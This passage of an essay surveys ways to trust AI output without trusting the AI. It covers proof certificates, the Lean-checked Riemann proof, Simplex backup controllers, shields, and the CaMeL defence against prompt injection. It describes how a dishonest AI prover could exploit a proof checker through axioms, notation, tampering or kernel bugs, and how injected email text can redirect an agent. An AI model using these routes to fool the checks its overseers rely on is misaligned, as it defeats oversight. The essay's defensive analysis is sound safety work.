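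Ammann's plan acknowledges that as AI takes over the work of proof, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Ammann also lists as unsolved a problem that Dickson had raised: how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Tamper-resistant hardware could help, but someone would still have to confirm that the factory built what the proof describes.

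One of the plan's proposals is to check, while the system runs, whether the world still fits the model. The warehouse robot could measure its own braking and, if the floor had halved its grip, slow to 1.6 metres per second, where it needs only 1.44 metres to stop. This works if the robot brakes on the wet floor before it meets an obstacle there, but the measurement comes too late if the first wet patch is just in front of a person.

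## Checking outputs and surrounding software instead of the network

Omohundro would leave a network's weights alone and require a proof with each action it proposes. People have long relied on such checks for results that are hard to find but easy to verify. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417, which anyone can confirm by multiplying. The check works the same whether the factors came from a great mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network. But it confirms only that the two numbers multiply to 4,294,967,297, not that 6,700,417 is prime.

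### Certificates

Sometimes a checker needs more than the answer. Euclid's method finds that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. Dividing each by 21 confirms that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the largest. If the program also returns the numbers 7 and −3, a checker can work out

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The multipliers 7 and −3 are a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm a result without trusting whatever produced it. This checker needs only basic arithmetic, however complicated the program that found the answer.

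A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the theorem is stated correctly, in principle it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Writing proofs is therefore a good task for an AI that nobody understands.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The points where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Reading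 one line a second without a break would take more than six months. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They could do this because Lean stores a finished proof as a huge expression in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. If a step applies "the square of an even number is even" to 6, the kernel checks that the conclusion is about the square of 6 and that the proof contains a valid argument that 6 is even. The kernel needs no information about how Claude thought of the step.

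*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the whole proof as a 62-gigabyte data file. A program called con-leche checked its 1.47 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language, took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped to check its own proof. That would be a weakness if theirs were the only checks, but dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers.

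Mathematicians did not have to understand the argument before the proof could be checked. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A shorter Lean version of the proof, at 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

### Is it the right theorem?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check a two-line definition from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which Sutherland reproduces. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if zeta of s is 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but a Lean function must return something everywhere. Experts had examined this definition and the definition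 of zeta it relies on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's proof.

Few new theorems have formal statements that are easy to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because they could not prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code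 compiled could easily be misled.

Long definitions are another problem. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof it came from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. The Lean theorem is still proved, but mathematicians can't assume that every step in the written proof is right.

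### Provers that exploit the checker

A Lean file can define new notation, add axioms and run programs while it compiles. A dishonest prover could use these powers to make a trivial statement look like the Riemann hypothesis, or to tamper with the computer that checks it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

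1. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the theorem, with a placeholder instead of a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the prover's solution in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which can't run anything.
3. It checks that both files state the same theorem, including every definition the theorem depends on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. One or more kernels check the exported proof outside the sandbox.

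*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, illustrates the fourth step with a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as correct. Lean had two ways of evaluating a text function, and they gave different results for a piece of text at an enormous position. Any statement follows from such a contradiction. But the proof relied on an extra axiom that Lean's compiler is correct, so comparator would have rejected it.

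If a question is badly posed, comparator can accept a useless answer. Lean's *Comparator* describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the questioner expects "true" or "false". A prover can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. Somebody therefore has to look at the answer whenever the prover supplies part of the statement to be proved.

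The kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old copy of nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the report.

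Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was skeptical of second checkers after this episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof accepted by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. No published proof had used those mistakes, but a second checker would have rejected any that did.

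Since then, Lean has gained proof checkers that are themselves verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. If standard set theory is consistent, the con-leche algorithm can't accept a proof of a falsehood. A Rust translation, con-ron, guards against bugs in Lean's compiler. The Riemann proof passed both, as well as Lean's official kernel. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). With these checkers in place, people would not have to rely on agents continuing to behave this way.

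### When no exact specification exists

Checking the Riemann proof established one theorem but gave no assurance about Claude's other answers. Many of those answers have no exact specification, so they cannot have certificates. For example, developers would like AI to help choose which safety research to pursue, but a kernel cannot check the claim "this is the better proposal".

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such choices. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals for safety experiments from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers scored higher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.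 With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

A deeper difficulty is that experts would disagree with the official answer almost a quarter of the time, even on pairs selected for clear preferences. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was only 53%. A model trained to match these labels would learn the researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

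Models do much better when an experiment can answer the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable scores and had them design a series of experiments while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, using computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper, so the results don't conflict.

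### A verified backup controller

Engineers who can't check whether each output is good can still limit the damage from a bad one. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, a complicated controller runs the system, with a simple, verified one as a backup. In Sha's sorting example, the computer runs a fast, unverified sorter, checks whether the result is in order, and uses a slow but proven sorter if it isn't.

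A computer can discard a badly sorted list, but a robot can't take back a collision, so its monitor has to act in advance. Let R be the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the robot safe from then on. The monitor leaves the network in control until the next check only if

every state the robot could reach by then, whatever the network does, is in R

The warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the robot could travel 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over whenever an obstacle is within 3.2 metres. Checking ten times a second reduces that distance to 1.4 metres, so the backup takes over less often.

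By induction, the robot starts in R and is still in R at every check. The proof doesn't use the network's weights. Because the monitor allows for anything the network might do, the guarantee holds even if the network outputs the commands most likely to cause an accident, as long as it can't tamper with the monitor, the backup or the sensors. But the network may still send the robot to the wrong shelf, or trigger the backup so often that the robot gets nothing done.

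Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested a Simplex system for drones, called SOTER, in 2019. On one course, an unproved fast controller took about 10 seconds but was unsafe, the safe controller took 24 seconds, and the combination took 14. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unproved controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and the backups took over 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times because the operating system did not run the backup soon enough after the monitor triggered it, as the proof had assumed it would.

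### Shields

A shield checks each action before it happens and blocks the unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described shields for learned controllers in 2018. Engineers first model the surroundings and list the forbidden states. A program then searches backwards from those states to find every state from which the controller might be unable to avoid a forbidden one. The shield blocks any action that could lead to such a state.

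A simplified version of their water tank example shows why the shield has to look ahead. The tank has a capacity of 100 litres, and its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for three seconds once opened. If the network opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank may hold 99 litres after two seconds and overflow in the third. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres.

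If the model of the tank is right, the tank never overflows, whatever the network has learned. The network may still waste energy or choose badly among the permitted actions. In the team's simulated tasks, networks with a shield followed the rules even while learning, and often learned at least as fast as those without one.

A shield that guards against every possible mishap may block almost every action. In 2020 Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues instead blocked an action only if it was much riskier than the safest one available. Their shield helped a learning program win many more games of Pac-Man, but the program could still lose. The search for safe actions also suffers from state explosion, and a shield for a general-purpose AI would need a model of everything the AI can affect. Building such a model was also the hard part of ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper.

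### CaMeL

An AI agent that reads a user's email may find a message telling it to send the user's files to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that separates instructions from data.

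Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.

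Text in the notes can't add a step to the program. The notes could still contain a false address for Bob, so before any risky step the software checks a policy, for example that documents may go only to people who already have permission to read them. If the step would violate the policy, the software refuses or asks the user.

This guarantee holds only if the software and policies are correct. It doesn't ensure that what the models write is true, so a malicious email can still make the second model produce a misleading summary. Some information can also leak indirectly, for instance through the number of times a program repeats a step. CaMeL also relies on the first model to write a program that does what the user asked. It protects the user from outsiders, whereas a Simplex monitor also protects against the network itself.

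On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive, but these drawbacks are modest for an agent with access to a bank account.

### What industrial standards accept

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, rely most heavily on outer safeguards. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. Under the related IEC 61511, the system that shuts a plant down in an emergency is normally separate from the one that runs it, and engineers may assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from the ordinary control system. A company can therefore let a neural network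 adjust a distillation column without proving anything about the network's weights, if separate equipment can shut the column down safely.

In aviation, the ASTM F3269 standard covers aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It describes a design much like Simplex, in which a trusted monitor switches to a trusted backup. Another approach is to build confidence in the network itself, as in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance, which supplements software standards such as DO-178C. Under this guidance, developers are expected to define the conditions in which the network will operate, justify their training data and show that the network performs well on new inputs. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not networks that keep learning in flight.

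Carmakers can't rely on outer safeguards to the same extent. A monitor that brakes for pedestrians needs their positions, which usually come from a neural network. Radar and laser sensors provide a partly independent check, but software still has to distinguish a person from a road sign in their signals. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, therefore calls for a safety argument that combines evidence about the training data, test results, backup measures and monitoring on the road.
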